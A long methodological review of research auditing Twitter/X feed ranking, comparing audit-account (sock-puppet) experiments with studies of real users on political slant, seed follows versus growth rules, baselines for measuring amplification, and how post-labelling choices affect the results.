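| *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* | 376 real users | February 2023 | Right-leaning accounts gained visibility, left-leaning ones lost it |
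| Gauthier and colleagues | Several hundred real users | Summer 2023 | Conservative posts +19.9%, liberal posts +3.1% |
| Morosini and colleagues | 826 audit accounts | November 2024 | Right-leaning posts +23.3%, left-leaning posts −6.1% (compatible with zero) |

The measures differ, but the direction is the same under two owners and with both kinds of account, which counts against the claim that audit accounts cannot be used to learn anything about real feeds. The reanalysis of Milli's data also suggests a reason for the shift, because the right's advantage vanished once the researchers allowed for Musk's replies and retweets, for verification, and for how agitating an account's posts were. They conclude that Twitter rewarded certain behaviour more than it rewarded conservatism, which may be so, although the reader's feed still moved to the right.

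Although the percentages were similar, the feeds were quite different. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed for Gauthier's participants and 14.9 percent for Morosini's personas. Liberal posts made up 32 percent for the real people and 6.5 percent for the personas, although left-leaning accounts outnumbered right-leaning ones in both samples. The studies differ in year and in how they labelled posts, but the most likely explanation is that the real people had built up their follow lists over years, while the personas chose theirs from X's suggestions. An audit account may therefore give a roughly correct estimate of the effect of ranking even if few people have a feed like its own.

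The two methods agree less about news. Both show that ranking reduces it: links nearly vanished from the ranked feeds of Duskin's accounts, and posts by news organisations were 58 percent rarer in the ranked feeds in Gauthier's data. But the remaining links were less reliable for Duskin's left-leaning and neutral accounts, while the real users studied in late 2023 got slightly more reliable sources. Twitter had changed owners and much of its staff in between, so the difference may not come from the method.

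The studies also don't settle whether ranking confines people to like-minded views, because results from real users differ as much from one another as from bot results. Ye's automated partisan accounts and Bouchaud's left-wing volunteers saw more of their own side. Bouchaud's centre-right volunteers saw less of theirs, and so did the people whose feeds were locked in 2023, at least for news.

### Replies from researchers who use audit accounts

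Morosini and colleagues concede that human participants behave more realistically than any software, but they object that participants are expensive to recruit and that a researcher can't study a type of user who doesn't sign up. They add that people arrive with preferences and past exposure that nobody can fully observe, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these from the algorithm's.

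Recruitment has limited the published studies. Bouchaud and colleagues could draw no conclusions about far-right users, and 76.7 percent of Milli's participants leaned left. YouGov contacted 13,265 people for the 2023 experiment, and 9,831 of them were active enough on X to qualify, but only half of those completed it. Although participants could earn up to ten dollars, fewer than 800 ran the extension that recorded their feeds. Such extensions also miss what people read on their phones.

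The objection that real users bring their own histories matters most when researchers want to know how an account's first connections shape its later feed. They can't rerun a real person's past ten years with a different first friend. Randomly assigning feeds partly solves this by balancing people's histories between groups, but it can only test what happens from then on. An audit account starts with no history, so a researcher can assign its first follow and keep a complete record of everything after that.

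Privacy also limits studies of real users. Gauthier's team published its data without the text of the posts, the account names or the follow lists, so other researchers can't check its classifications. Publishing an audit account's follow list wouldn't reveal whom a real user follows.

Only the platform can run an experiment like Huszár's, and it decides who may see the data. Independent studies depend on the platform too, though less obviously. Before Twitter tightened access to its API in 2023, Bouchaud's team relied on it for friends' posts and Milli's team for the chronological feeds. Gauthier's team avoided the API by having its extension record the first 100 posts of each feed in the participant's browser.

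## Is it the first follow or the rule for adding more?

Chen and colleagues concluded from their drifters that a Twitter user's early connections strongly influence what they later see. But a drifter didn't keep most of its early connections. Each one started with 11 friends, and by mid-November 2019 the average drifter had 223. The program had picked nearly all of them, using the same rule for all 15 accounts. An experiment with a single rule can't show whether the seed decided where a drifter ended up or mattered only because of the rule.

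### How a drifter's friend list grows

The published probabilities are enough to work out how the list grows. Suppose a drifter performs 25 actions a day, the middle of its usual range. The program draws "follow" a quarter of the time and "unfollow" a tenth of the time. Below 50 friends, where every unfollow turns into a follow, that makes:

25 × (0.25 + 0.10) = 8.75 new friends a day

At that rate the drifter goes from 11 friends to 50 in four and a half days. From then on unfollowing works, and the net gain drops:

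25 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 3.75 friends a day

The gain stops once a drifter has 113 more friends than followers. A drifter with no followers would reach that limit after another 17 days, about three weeks into an experiment that lasted nearly 21 weeks.

When a drifter reaches its friend limit, it unfollows accounts instead of following them, so its friend count stays about one below the limit. The mid-November counts, which average 111.8 more friends than followers, fit this very well.

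The accounts each drifter followed kept changing, though. The average drifter had performed 3,345 actions by then, of which about 1,170 should have been follows or unfollows. To gain a net 212 friends, it must have followed about 690 accounts and dropped about 480. The program is more likely to unfollow older friends. In a list of 112, the oldest friend it may drop is about 110 times as likely to be dropped as the newest. By this estimate, a drifter would have unfollowed almost all of its original friends, apart from the seed, within two months.

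The program can't unfollow the seed, and its rule for adding accounts drew 90 percent of follows from the existing friends' network or feed. The remaining 10 percent were the drifter's own followers, many of whom had presumably come across it in the same part of the network. The program never followed anyone from a search, a trending topic or a random sample of Twitter.

So a drifter that starts by following Breitbart is likely to stay near it. Whether an ordinary newcomer who follows Breitbart would do the same depends on how they find other people to follow.

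### Same candidates, two rules

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin and colleagues used the 20 accounts they grew from Senate candidates in 2022 to try two rules for adding friends. The accounts were paired so that both rules started from the same first friend, and each account added friends twice a day.

One account in each pair, the suggestion account, followed everyone in Twitter's "Who to Follow" box, usually two or three people, then refreshed the page and did the same again. The other, the retweet account, fetched the latest 200 posts in its home timeline and listed everyone its friends had retweeted. It then followed six of them, drawn at random, with better odds for those who appeared more often. This selection resembles the way the drifters found friends. The team left all the profiles blank and skipped the interests that Twitter asks new users to choose.

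For comparison, the team sampled 100 of each candidate's 2,000 most recent real followers, which left 928 people after deletions and suspensions. An audit account stopped adding friends once it had as many as the median real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

The team labelled friends as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on whom they retweeted, using the same 80 percent threshold as in the study of the feeds. People who never retweeted anything political therefore counted as neutral. The table gives the average share of friends who leaned the same way as the seed.

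| Seed | Suggestion accounts | Retweet accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate | 19.63% | 78.91% | 42.52% |
| Democratic candidate | 40.53% | 51.23% | 46.69% |

The rule for adding more accounts made a 59-point difference for accounts that began with a Republican and an 11-point difference for those that began with a Democrat. Two accounts that began with a Republican and took Twitter's suggestions ended up with more left-leaning than right-leaning friends. All five accounts that began with a Republican and used the retweet rule ended up with a strong majority of right-leaning friends.

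The first day probably explains much of this. A retweet account has only one friend at that point, the candidate, so its first six new friends must be people the candidate has retweeted. Candidates mostly retweet allies during a campaign. Twitter's suggestions favoured big accounts instead. The typical friend of a Republican-seeded suggestion account had about 232,000 followers, compared with 29,000 for a retweet account.

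Duskin and colleagues describe the suggestion networks as more politically diverse and support this with the E–I index, which compares ties outside a group (E) with ties inside it (I):

(E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all ties are inside the group, to +1, when all are outside. The Republican-seeded suggestion accounts scored 0.61, which the researchers take as a sign of more ties across party lines. But the score only restates the table's split of 19.63 percent inside and 80.37 percent outside, and it counts neutral friends as outsiders. An account that followed mostly singers and footballers would score just as high. The researchers' other description of these networks, "less politically focused", is safer.

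The suggestion networks were also more tightly knit. Among Republican-seeded accounts, the density of links between an account's friends was 0.19 for suggestion accounts and 0.13 for retweet accounts. Among Democratic-seeded accounts, it was 0.18 and 0.07. Links in the suggestion networks were more often mutual (72 percent against 61 percent for Republican seeds, and 77 percent against 61 percent for Democratic seeds). With the audit account removed, the friends of a Republican-seeded retweet account formed 31 separate clusters on average, and those of a Republican-seeded suggestion account formed 18.

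Chen and colleagues treated a dense neighbourhood as a sign of an echo chamber, but Twitter's suggestions produced dense neighbourhoods with less political agreement in them. Density still seems to work for comparing seeds under one rule, but it doesn't work for comparing rules. Among the retweet accounts, the Republican-seeded ones had denser and more partisan networks, just as the Right drifters did.

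For each account, Duskin and colleagues then counted how many of the posts its friends published from 6 to 12 November, the week of the vote, related to false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the election. The account could have seen these posts, whether or not its feed showed them.

| Seed | Suggestion accounts | Retweet accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate | 102.4 posts (0.21%) | 1,439.4 (0.74%) | 1,174 (0.62%) |
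| Democratic candidate | 44.5 posts (0.076%) | 66.6 (0.065%) | 342 (0.11%) |

The percentages are shares of everything the friends posted. For accounts that began with a Democrat, the rule for adding friends hardly mattered. Among those that began with a Republican, every suggestion account had a lower share of rumours than the median real follower, and every retweet account had a higher one.

### What an audit with one rule can claim

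Most audits that vary the seed use a single rule for growth, or none. They estimate the effect of the seed under that rule, g:

effect of seed under g = Y(Republican seed, g) − Y(Democratic seed, g)

Y is any outcome, such as the share of election rumours in friends' posts. With Twitter's suggestions, the effect of following a Republican first is 0.21 − 0.076, or about 0.13 percentage points. With friends' retweets it is 0.74 − 0.065, or about 0.68 points, five times as much. A team that had tested only one of these rules would have published its number as the effect of following a Republican first, but the number would have been right only for users who find friends that way.

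The drifter experiment used a friends-of-friends rule as a stand-in for Twitter's own suggestions. Three years later, the real suggestions moved Republican-seeded accounts away from the right. Twitter may have changed its suggestions in between, and the later accounts started from a Senate candidate rather than Breitbart. Still, drifters with access to the real suggestions might well have ended up less far to the right.

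The two experiments support each other on the difference between left and right. The Left drifters moved towards the centre and the Right drifters didn't, and Duskin's retweet accounts likewise kept a Republican seed's politics much better than a Democratic seed's. Accounts in both experiments found new friends through what their existing friends did, so this difference is fairly well established for that kind of growth.

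Other audits don't separate the effect of the first follow from that of the rule for adding more. Ye's accounts never added a friend, so their results describe only the list they were given. Morosini and colleagues had each persona choose its first friends from X's own suggestions, so the seed and the growth rule came from the same persona and platform, and their effects can't be separated. Duskin and colleagues analysed the feeds of their 2022 accounts by grouping the accounts according to the friends they ended up with, and treated the growth rule as a source of random variation. That is sensible for studying ranking, but it doesn't explain how an account comes to have those friends.

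### Seeds crossed with rules on Weibo

*Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, that varied both the first follows and the rule for adding more. The experiment used 128 bots, with 30 to 34 for each combination of two topics and two rules. Each bot started by following two or three accounts that mostly posted about its topic, either entertainment or science and technology. Every two to four hours, it looked at the latest 50 messages from the accounts it followed, in chronological order, so Weibo's ranking had no effect.

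Under the selective rule, a bot picked a random repost about its own topic and followed the account it came from. A text classifier sorted the messages, and at least three people checked its classifications. Under the indifferent rule, the bot picked a repost on any topic and followed its source. Bots stopped following new accounts once they had 150 friends. Bots with the same topic started with the same friends under both rules.

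| Starting topic | Friends on that topic at the end, selective rule | Friends on that topic at the end, indifferent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 85.32% | 15.27% |
| Science and technology | 35.33% | 14.51% |

If Min and colleagues had used only the selective rule, they would have found that an entertainment seed traps its follower and a science seed doesn't. With only the indifferent rule, they would have found that neither seed has a lasting effect. The messages the bots saw followed a similar pattern for entertainment, whose share fell from 77 percent at the start to 64 percent at the end under the selective rule and 19 percent under the indifferent one.

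The indifferent rule is nearly the same as Duskin's retweet rule, yet the indifferent rule erased the starting interest on Weibo, while Duskin's preserved a Republican one on Twitter. The most likely reason is that people who love film stars also repost recipes and football, whereas committed partisans in an election season repost other partisans. If so, the effect of a growth rule depends on what the friends repost. However, *Endogenetic structure* covered hobbies rather than politics, and no published audit has run the same rule on both.

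### The argument that the rule matters little

Some simulations suggest that the rule for choosing new friends makes little difference in the end. In *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 users with 400 follow links and random opinions between −1 and +1. At each step, one user reads the latest ten messages from friends and shifts towards those already close to their own opinion. The user may then unfollow someone who shared a message they disagreed with and follow somebody new.

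The researchers tried three ways of choosing the replacement: anyone at random, the original author of a repost on the user's screen, or someone who had recently posted messages the user agreed with. All three produced a similar number of opinion groups. In this model, dropping people one disagrees with creates the echo chamber. Two of the researchers, Chen and Menczer, also worked on the drifters.

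*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) is consistent with this. In its simulations, polarisation rose sharply when users dropped connections because of differing opinions. The results were milder, and similar to each other, when users dropped connections at random or based on number of connections.

This is a serious argument about people, but it applies poorly to the audits. The drifters unfollowed old friends regardless of what they posted, and Duskin's accounts unfollowed nobody. Without the political unfollowing that made the simulated outcomes converge, there is no reason to expect different growth rules to produce the same outcome.

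Even in the simulation, the rule affected how fast users settled into their final groups. Those who replaced friends with like-minded posters settled more than twice as fast as users under the other two rules. Following the original posters of reposted messages doubled the number of closed triangles, in which one user's message can reach another both directly and through a third. An audit lasts weeks or months, so it may well measure accounts before they settle, when a difference in speed looks the same as a difference in where they end up.

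### Limits of the evidence

Duskin's comparison used five accounts for each combination of party and rule, except for Democratic seeds with Twitter's suggestions, which had four because Twitter permanently suspended one. Each candidate had only one account per rule, so an odd result might come from the candidate or from luck. The 59-point gap on the Republican side is too wide for that to matter much, but the 11-point gap on the Democratic side could easily be chance, so it doesn't support any conclusion.

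Chance had the most influence in the first steps, when a single follow made up a large part of an account's list. Duskin and colleagues suspect that early random choices explain the Republican-seeded accounts that ended up with mostly left-leaning friends, and two Democratic-seeded accounts that ended up with few. They also concede that starting with one friend is artificial, since a real newcomer follows several accounts at once and all of them probably affect what Twitter suggests next. Twitter temporarily froze some accounts when they added friends, so the networks grew at different rates.

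The real followers fell between the two rules, both in their friends' politics and, on the Republican side, in rumours, as one would expect if people take some suggestions and also follow some of the accounts their friends retweet. Real people also find accounts in the ranked feed, which may push them in the opposite direction from the suggestions. In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of the ranked feed made X users more likely to follow conservatives, whereas the "Who to Follow" box of 2022 had led Republican-seeded accounts away from conservatives.

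A better test would use several seeds on each side, at least three rules for adding accounts (friends' retweets, the platform's suggestions and no growth) and several identical accounts for each combination. Six seeds, three rules and five accounts per combination would need 90 accounts, fewer than Ye and colleagues ran in 2024. If the gap between left-wing and right-wing seeds stayed the same size under every rule, Chen's claim about early connections would hold in general. If it varied, researchers would have to specify which kind of newcomer their findings describe. The spread among the five identical accounts would show how much of any gap was due to chance.

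## What should the ranked feed be compared with?

An experiment that varied both seeds and growth rules would show how an account's friends affect its feed, but it would only compare ranked feeds with one another. To learn what ranking does, a researcher needs to compare the ranked feed with what it would have contained without ranking. Suppose 18 percent of the posts in an audit account's ranked feed lean right. From that figure alone, a researcher can't tell whether this is more than the account's friends posted, less than X shows to most people, or exactly what the account would have seen without ranking.

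Researchers have used four comparisons.

| Ranked feed compared with | Used by | What a gap can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friends' posts | Chen and colleagues, Bouchaud and colleagues | Whether the feed favours some friends over others | How the platform treats strangers' posts |
| Other users' chronological feeds | Huszár and colleagues | How far ranking widens or narrows an author's audience | What ranking does to one particular feed |
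| The ranked feeds of politically balanced accounts | Ye and colleagues | How recommendations change with the accounts followed | A slant that all ranked feeds share |
| The same account's chronological feed | Morosini and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues | The whole change from switching feeds | Whether the change comes from reordering friends' posts or from adding strangers' posts |

### Friends' posts

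Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether Twitter showed their drifters a fair sample of what the drifters' friends had posted. Every day they averaged the political scores of the latest 50 posts in a drifter's home timeline (s_h) and of 500 posts by its friends (s_f), and subtracted one from the other:

feed bias = s_h − s_f

If the friends' posts average +0.30 and the feed averages +0.25, the bias is −0.05, so the feed is slightly to the left of the friends' posts. The researchers made USA Today the centre of the scale by subtracting its average score (0.058 for links and −0.246 for hashtags) from every post's score. This choice of zero point doesn't affect the bias, because the same constant is subtracted from both averages and cancels.

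For each of the five groups, they ran the test once with hashtag scores and once with link scores. The table gives the direction of the bias and its size as Cohen's d, which here is the average daily difference divided by the standard deviation of the daily differences. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Drifters | Bias by hashtags | Bias by links |
|---|---|---|
| Left | To the left, 0.30 | To the right, 0.21 |
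| Centre-Left | To the right, 0.13 | To the left, 0.12 |
| Centre | To the right, 0.09 | To the left, 0.76 |
| Centre-Right | To the right, 0.24 | To the left, 0.21 |
| Right | To the left, 0.56 | To the left, 0.26 |

The two methods disagree on the direction of the bias in four of the five groups. They agree only for the Right drifters, whose feeds were a little more moderate than their friends' posts. Chen and colleagues concluded that there was no strong or consistent evidence of political bias in the feed. The evidence was certainly not consistent, but whether it was strong is more debatable, because a d of 0.76 means that the Centre drifters' feeds were to the left of their friends' posts on roughly three days in four. However, d measures the bias relative to its daily variation, so even a large value can correspond to a tiny shift on the political scale.

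The main weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the home timeline came from Twitter's API and was not the ranked feed. They therefore compared two samples of the friends' posts, and one would expect a result near zero however biased the ranking was. Even the gaps they found may come from the sampling. The latest 50 posts in a timeline come mostly from friends who post often or have just posted, and if those friends lean further left than the rest, s_h will be lower than s_f even without interference from Twitter.

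The comparison would also miss posts that Twitter had deleted, because they would be absent from both sides. Chen and colleagues suggest that Twitter's removal of low-credibility content and abusive accounts could push the whole system towards the centre.

Some of their conclusions are too strong for this test. They refer to the "political neutrality of the news feed curation" and find no evidence of intentional interference by the platform, but an analysis without the ranked feed had little chance of finding any. A manuscript version went further. It mentioned critics who believed that platforms censored political speech and therefore wanted to revoke Section 230, the US law that protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what users post, and added, "Our findings do not support such claims." The journal version omits that passage and says only that the result could inform the debate.

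Friends' posts work better as a comparison when the researcher has the real ranked feed. Bouchaud and colleagues collected it from their volunteers' browsers, so they could compare a group's share of the feed with its share of everything the friends had published. They left out retweets, about 11 percent of the feed, because a retweet involves two accounts and it isn't clear which one the system amplified.

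The researchers also had to choose a period for the comparison. About three quarters of the posts in the feeds were less than 12 hours old. Comparing each session only with what friends had posted in the preceding hours would have hidden Twitter's tendency to show recent posts. They regarded that tendency as part of the algorithm's effect, so they added up two weeks of posts on both sides. As a result, a friend who posts while the volunteer is asleep may count as suppressed, even if the algorithm doesn't rank that friend's posts lower for any other reason.

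This comparison counts posts rather than people, which strongly affects who appears to gain. Friends who published fewer than about 1.4 tweets a week gained 162 percent, while those who published more than ten a day lost 22 percent. Twitter may well have favoured the friends who posted least, but anyone who thinks each friend deserves equal space would say the same feed partly corrected an imbalance.

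### The chronological feed

A chronological feed has the same imbalance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed as a random draw from the posts of followed accounts, so an account that posts three times as much gets three times the visibility. Suppose a user follows ten left-leaning accounts that each post twice a day and ten right-leaning accounts that each post six times a day. The chronological feed has 20 left-leaning and 60 right-leaning posts, so it is 75 percent right-leaning. A ranking system that gave every followed account equal space would cut the right-leaning share to 50 percent, and an auditor comparing the two feeds would report that the algorithm suppresses right-leaning content by a third.

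The chronological feed is not politically neutral, but it is still the natural comparison for many purposes, because platforms offer it and users can switch to it. A regulator who wants to know what would change if ranking were turned off needs this comparison.

The chronological feed also depends on earlier ranking. The accounts that people newly followed during Gauthier's experiment raised the conservative share of their chronological feeds by 9 points, or 60 percent, which implies a rise from about 15 to about 24 percent. If the conservative share of the ranked feed were 27 percent throughout, an audit at the start would measure an amplification of 27/15 − 1, or 80 percent, and an audit seven weeks later would measure 27/24 − 1, or 12.5 percent. The algorithm would seem to have become much fairer, but only because it had changed the chronological feed.

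Another limit is that the chronological feed contains no out-of-network posts except those that a friend has shared. An author whom the user doesn't follow normally has a share of zero there, so researchers can't calculate how much the system amplifies that author without dividing by zero. They can still compare kinds of content, such as political or toxic posts, because these appear in both feeds. Bouchaud and colleagues therefore calculated amplification only for friends. For strangers, they only described how their politics differed from those of the friends.

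Some critics object to the chronological comparison altogether. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* summarises their argument that ranking reflects preferences the system has learned from its users, so an audit that doesn't control for user behaviour can't show that the algorithm amplifies a kind of content. This is a good reason not to blame the engineers for every gap between the feeds, but the comparison can still accurately describe what an account gets when it switches feeds.

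X has since made the chronological feed harder to record. Social Media Today reports that Grok, X's AI model, now sorts the "Following" feed by predicted engagement, and that the change also affects what users see when they log in. Users can still switch back to chronological order through a menu, according to NDTV. An audit script written for the old design would open the "Following" tab and record a ranked feed as its unranked comparison. This error would probably make the effect of ranking look smaller than it is. X says that the change may matter less to people who follow fewer than 200 accounts. Most audit accounts in the published experiments fall below that number, but a careful auditor would still check the setting in every session.

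The change could also help auditors, because the newly sorted feed contains only friends' posts. Comparing it with the chronological feed would show the effect of reordering alone, without any strangers' posts. No published audit has yet made that comparison.

### Politically balanced accounts

Ye and colleagues wanted to study out-of-network posts, which have no chronological comparison, so they built a baseline from the ranked feeds of their 30 balanced accounts.

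They measured an author's exposure (E) by adding up the position weights of the author's posts, dividing by the total number of posts collected and multiplying by 1,000. The weight is close to 1 at the top of the feed, so an author who has one post at the very top of every 500-post feed, and no others, has an exposure of about 2. The amplification for left-leaning accounts is then

a = ((E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

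where both exposures are averages over the accounts in the group. Adding one to both terms keeps the formula working when an author never appears in the balanced feeds, since otherwise it would divide by zero. The addition also pulls every ratio towards 1, and it does so most for authors with little exposure. In each of the first three rows below, the author has four times as much exposure in the left-leaning feeds.

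| E_left | E_balanced | Amplification without the addition | Amplification with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | +300% | +273% |
| 4 | 1 | +300% | +150% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | +300% | +27% |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined | +100% |

An exposure of 2 requires a post at the top of every feed, so most authors must be in the range where the addition changes the result a lot. The result also depends on the unit, which is arbitrary. If Ye and colleagues had counted exposure per 100 posts instead of per 1,000, the author in the second row would have had exposures of 0.4 and 0.1, and an amplification of 27 percent instead of 150 percent.

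Adding one to both terms of each ratio makes the average figures for amplified authors, about 37 percent in left-leaning feeds and 30 percent in right-leaning ones, lower than the plain ratios would be. The gap between the two averages is hard to interpret, because it could come from a difference in how visible the authors were to begin with. The adjustment does not change the direction of any author's result.

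Balanced accounts can show that X recommends different strangers to people with different friends, but not whether X favours one side overall, because the balanced feeds come from the same ranking system. If X doubled the exposure of Elon Musk's posts for everybody, his exposure would double in the left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced feeds alike, and the ratio between them would hardly change. Ye and colleagues had to look for a general slant in the feeds of accounts that followed nobody, where they had no comparison.

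The balanced diet also reflects the researchers' idea of the political middle. Its outlets come from AllSides' centre-left and centre-right categories, and another rating service might have defined the middle differently. Ye and colleagues concede that the balanced accounts may not represent how X treats a wider range of users.

### Both feeds from one account

Twitter's internal experiment compared users who had ranking with users who didn't. Random assignment averages out the differences between the groups when there are millions of people, but it may not with a few dozen or a few hundred accounts. Most audits therefore show each account both feeds and compare the two for that account. Morosini's personas had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four in the ranked feed and four in the chronological one, at random times.

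For each account and day, the researchers calculated what share of the posts in each feed was, for example, toxic. They averaged the daily shares for each account and then averaged across accounts, so that an account with more active days didn't count for more. With R for the resulting average in the ranked feed and C for the average in the chronological feed, they reported

amplification = (R / C − 1) × 100%

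For their tests of age, gender and location they used the plain difference instead, which they call the algorithmic lift:

lift = R − C

They calculated the lift separately for each account and day. On many days an account's chronological feed contained no toxic posts, so a ratio would have required dividing by zero.

Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds by ratio rather than by difference can reverse a conclusion. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed, and their share was 39.2 percent higher in the ranked feed, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points. Political posts made up 38.0 percent of the chronological feed, and their share was 14.2 percent higher in the ranked feed, an increase of about 5.4 points. Toxic posts therefore increased more by ratio, but political posts increased more by difference.

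- Toxic: 3.9 × 1.392 = 5.4 percent of the ranked feed, a rise of about 1.5 points
- Political: 38.0 × 1.142 = 43.4 percent of the ranked feed, a rise of about 5.4 points

By the ratio, ranking favoured toxic posts nearly three times as strongly as political ones, but by the difference, it added more than three times as many political posts as toxic ones. Among the four kinds of content that ranking clearly increased, toxic posts come first and political posts last by the ratio, and the two swap places by the difference. Polarising posts are second and right-leaning posts third on both measures.

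The ratio is useful for studying what the system favours, and the difference for studying how much unwanted content a reader sees. But a ratio can make a rare thing sound alarming. In the study by Morosini and colleagues, an older stated age raised the share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, or eight posts in a thousand. They describe this as an increase of about 70 percent in the algorithm's "additional injection" of toxic content.

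In Gauthier's data, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 percent in their ranked feeds. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4 and 54.2 percent. The conservative share was therefore 72 percent higher in the ranked feed for Democrats and 3 percent higher for the other group, or 3.9 and 1.8 percentage points. The effect on Democrats was about 20 times as large in relative terms, but only about twice as large in percentage points.

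The result also depends on whether the share is calculated from all posts or only from political posts. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more common in the ranked feed as a share of all posts, but only 8 percent more common as a share of political posts, because ranking increased political content in general. Applying the same calculation to Morosini's averages reduces the 23.3 percent gain for right-leaning posts to about 8 percent (1.233 / 1.142). In both experiments, about two-thirds of the headline figure seems to come from the ranked feed showing more political content, rather than from that content being further right.

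### Different pools and spillover

Reading both feeds with the same account removes differences between accounts, but the two feeds still draw on different pools of posts, because only the ranked feed includes posts from strangers. Morosini and colleagues say that their ratio therefore measures the whole change from switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

An invented example shows what this hides. Suppose 15 percent of an account's chronological feed leans right, and its ranked feed is half friends' posts and half strangers' posts. If 15 percent of the friends' half and 22 percent of the strangers' half lean right, the total is 18.5 percent, and the amplification is 23 percent. This system doesn't favour right-leaning friends, but it adds strangers' posts that lean right more often. If 18.5 percent of each half leaned right, the amplification would be the same, but the system would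 also be favouring the account's right-leaning friends. A person who objects to the first system could ask X for fewer recommendations from strangers, but that would do much less about the second. A researcher can tell the two systems apart just by recording whether the account follows each post's author and reporting the two halves separately.

Spillover is the other problem, because what an account does in one feed may change the other. A like in the chronological feed affects what X puts in the ranked one. A follow made in the ranked feed adds a new author to the chronological one, as happened with the real users who started to follow conservative activists. Morosini's personas hardly ever followed anyone new, so this second kind of spillover was rare for them. Morosini and colleagues argue that any spillover would make the two feeds more alike, so the true amplification could only be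 larger than they measured.

They checked this by recalculating amplification over longer and longer periods, starting from each account's first day. They reasoned that amplification would keep falling if spillover were occurring.

| Content | First day | First 7 days | First 14 days | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +29.8% | +24.2% | +23.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | −21.7% | −6.2% | −6.1% | −6.1% |
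| Toxic | +37.9% | +42.5% | +39.4% | +39.2% |
| Polarising | +48.4% | +32.8% | +32.6% | +32.3% |

The figures for polarising and left-leaning posts move sharply towards zero in the first week and change little afterwards. Morosini and colleagues think that the algorithm was adjusting to each account before it settled down. That is plausible, but a spillover that ended within a week would produce the same pattern. The later stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each column includes all the days in the column before it. The median account was active for only 12 days, so the last two columns contain identical data for more than half of the accounts. Separate figures for the first, second and third weeks would have been a better test. It would be better still to have some accounts read only the ranked feed and others only the chronological one, and to compare them with the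 accounts that read both.

### Deciding which posts lean left or right

Every comparison of political content depends on a rule for scoring posts, and the published audits use very different ones.

| Researchers | What they score | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hashtags and links in the post | Similarity to #voteblue or #votered; who shares the linked site |
| Duskin and colleagues | The author | Whom the author retweets |
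| Bouchaud and colleagues | The author | Closeness to three French political leaders in a network of retweets |
| Ye and colleagues | The author | Ties to a party or partisan outlet, from profiles and sources such as Wikipedia |
| Morosini and colleagues | The text of the post | A language model's label |
| Milli and colleagues | The post | A rating by the person who read it |

Scores based on the author treat a senator's holiday greetings as partisan content. Scores based on the text avoid this but miss slant in the choice of topics. Ye's rule leaves many commentators unlabelled because they belong to no party or outlet. Bandy and Diakopoulos found far fewer links in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, so scores based on links would cover few of the ranked feed's posts. Scores based on hashtags go out of date. Chen and colleagues built their scale from tweets about the 2018 midterm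 elections and applied it in the second half of 2019, so slogans coined in between had no score.

Milli and colleagues asked readers to place each tweet between −2 (far left) and +2 (far right) and defined partisanship as the distance from zero. Their finding that the ranked feed was more partisan therefore doesn't show which side gained.

Morosini and colleagues used the language model gpt-oss-20b to sort posts into non-political, left, right and politically neutral, and checked its labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. They instructed the model to choose a side only if the post took a clear position, so a mention of Trump or an emotional reaction to the result was not enough. As a result, of the 38.0 percent of posts in the chronological feed that were political, 16.6 percentage points were classed as neutral, more than were classed as right-leaning. A rule that assigned sides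 more readily could have changed the balance considerably.

Labelling mistakes affect ratios and differences differently, even when they are equally common in both feeds. If a classifier misses a fifth of all toxic posts, the ratio stays the same and the difference shrinks by a fifth. If it wrongly flags some harmless posts, both shrink, and the ratio shrinks most when the content is rare. If the toxicity classifier behind Morosini's figures caught every toxic post but also flagged one harmless post in a hundred, the true toxic shares would be about 2.9 percent in the chronological feed and 4.5 percent in the ranked one. The difference would still be about 1.5 points, but the amplification would be 53 percent instead of 39.

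## How active should an audit account be?

An audit account's feed depends on how much it reads and does each day, as well as on whom it follows. Daily activity in the published designs varies by a factor of about a hundred. Chen and colleagues' drifter accounts performed 20 to 30 actions a day at irregular times, and none between midnight and 7 a.m. Duskin and colleagues' accounts logged in twice a day at fixed hours and read the first 50 posts of each of their two feeds, about 200 posts a day. Ye and colleagues' accounts scrolled through 2,000 to 3,000 posts a day.

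Morosini and colleagues gave their personas eight ten-minute sessions a day, but the personas read few posts. Based on the median of 12 active days, each account made decisions on roughly 25 posts a day, or three per session, probably because querying GPT-4o and opening replies took up most of the time.

### Where the numbers come from

Of these four, only the drifters' pace comes from data on real users. Chen and colleagues estimated it from a sample of active Twitter accounts and based the night-time break on research into when people use social media. Such a sample underrepresents people who only read, because they leave few actions to count. By mid-November 2019 the average drifter had posted or retweeted 835 times in 127 days, or about 200 times a month. Most American users hardly ever posted, so the drifters were about as active as a busy minority of users.

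The other three paces affect the data. Fixed hours matter most for the chronological feed, where the typical post was under an hour old in the *Auditing the audits* simulation. If every session were at nine in the morning, the account would mostly record what friends had posted since about eight, and a friend who only posts at lunchtime might never appear. Morosini's sessions at random times avoid this.

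Heavy reading creates a different problem. At five seconds a post, 2,500 posts would take a person three and a half hours. X's present system also filters out posts that the user has already seen. If the 2024 system did the same, each of Ye's four daily collections drew on posts that the earlier ones had not shown, and the accounts reached posts that somebody who reads 50 a day would never see. Ye's weights favour the top of each feed, but the top of the fourth collection gets the same weight as the top of the first.

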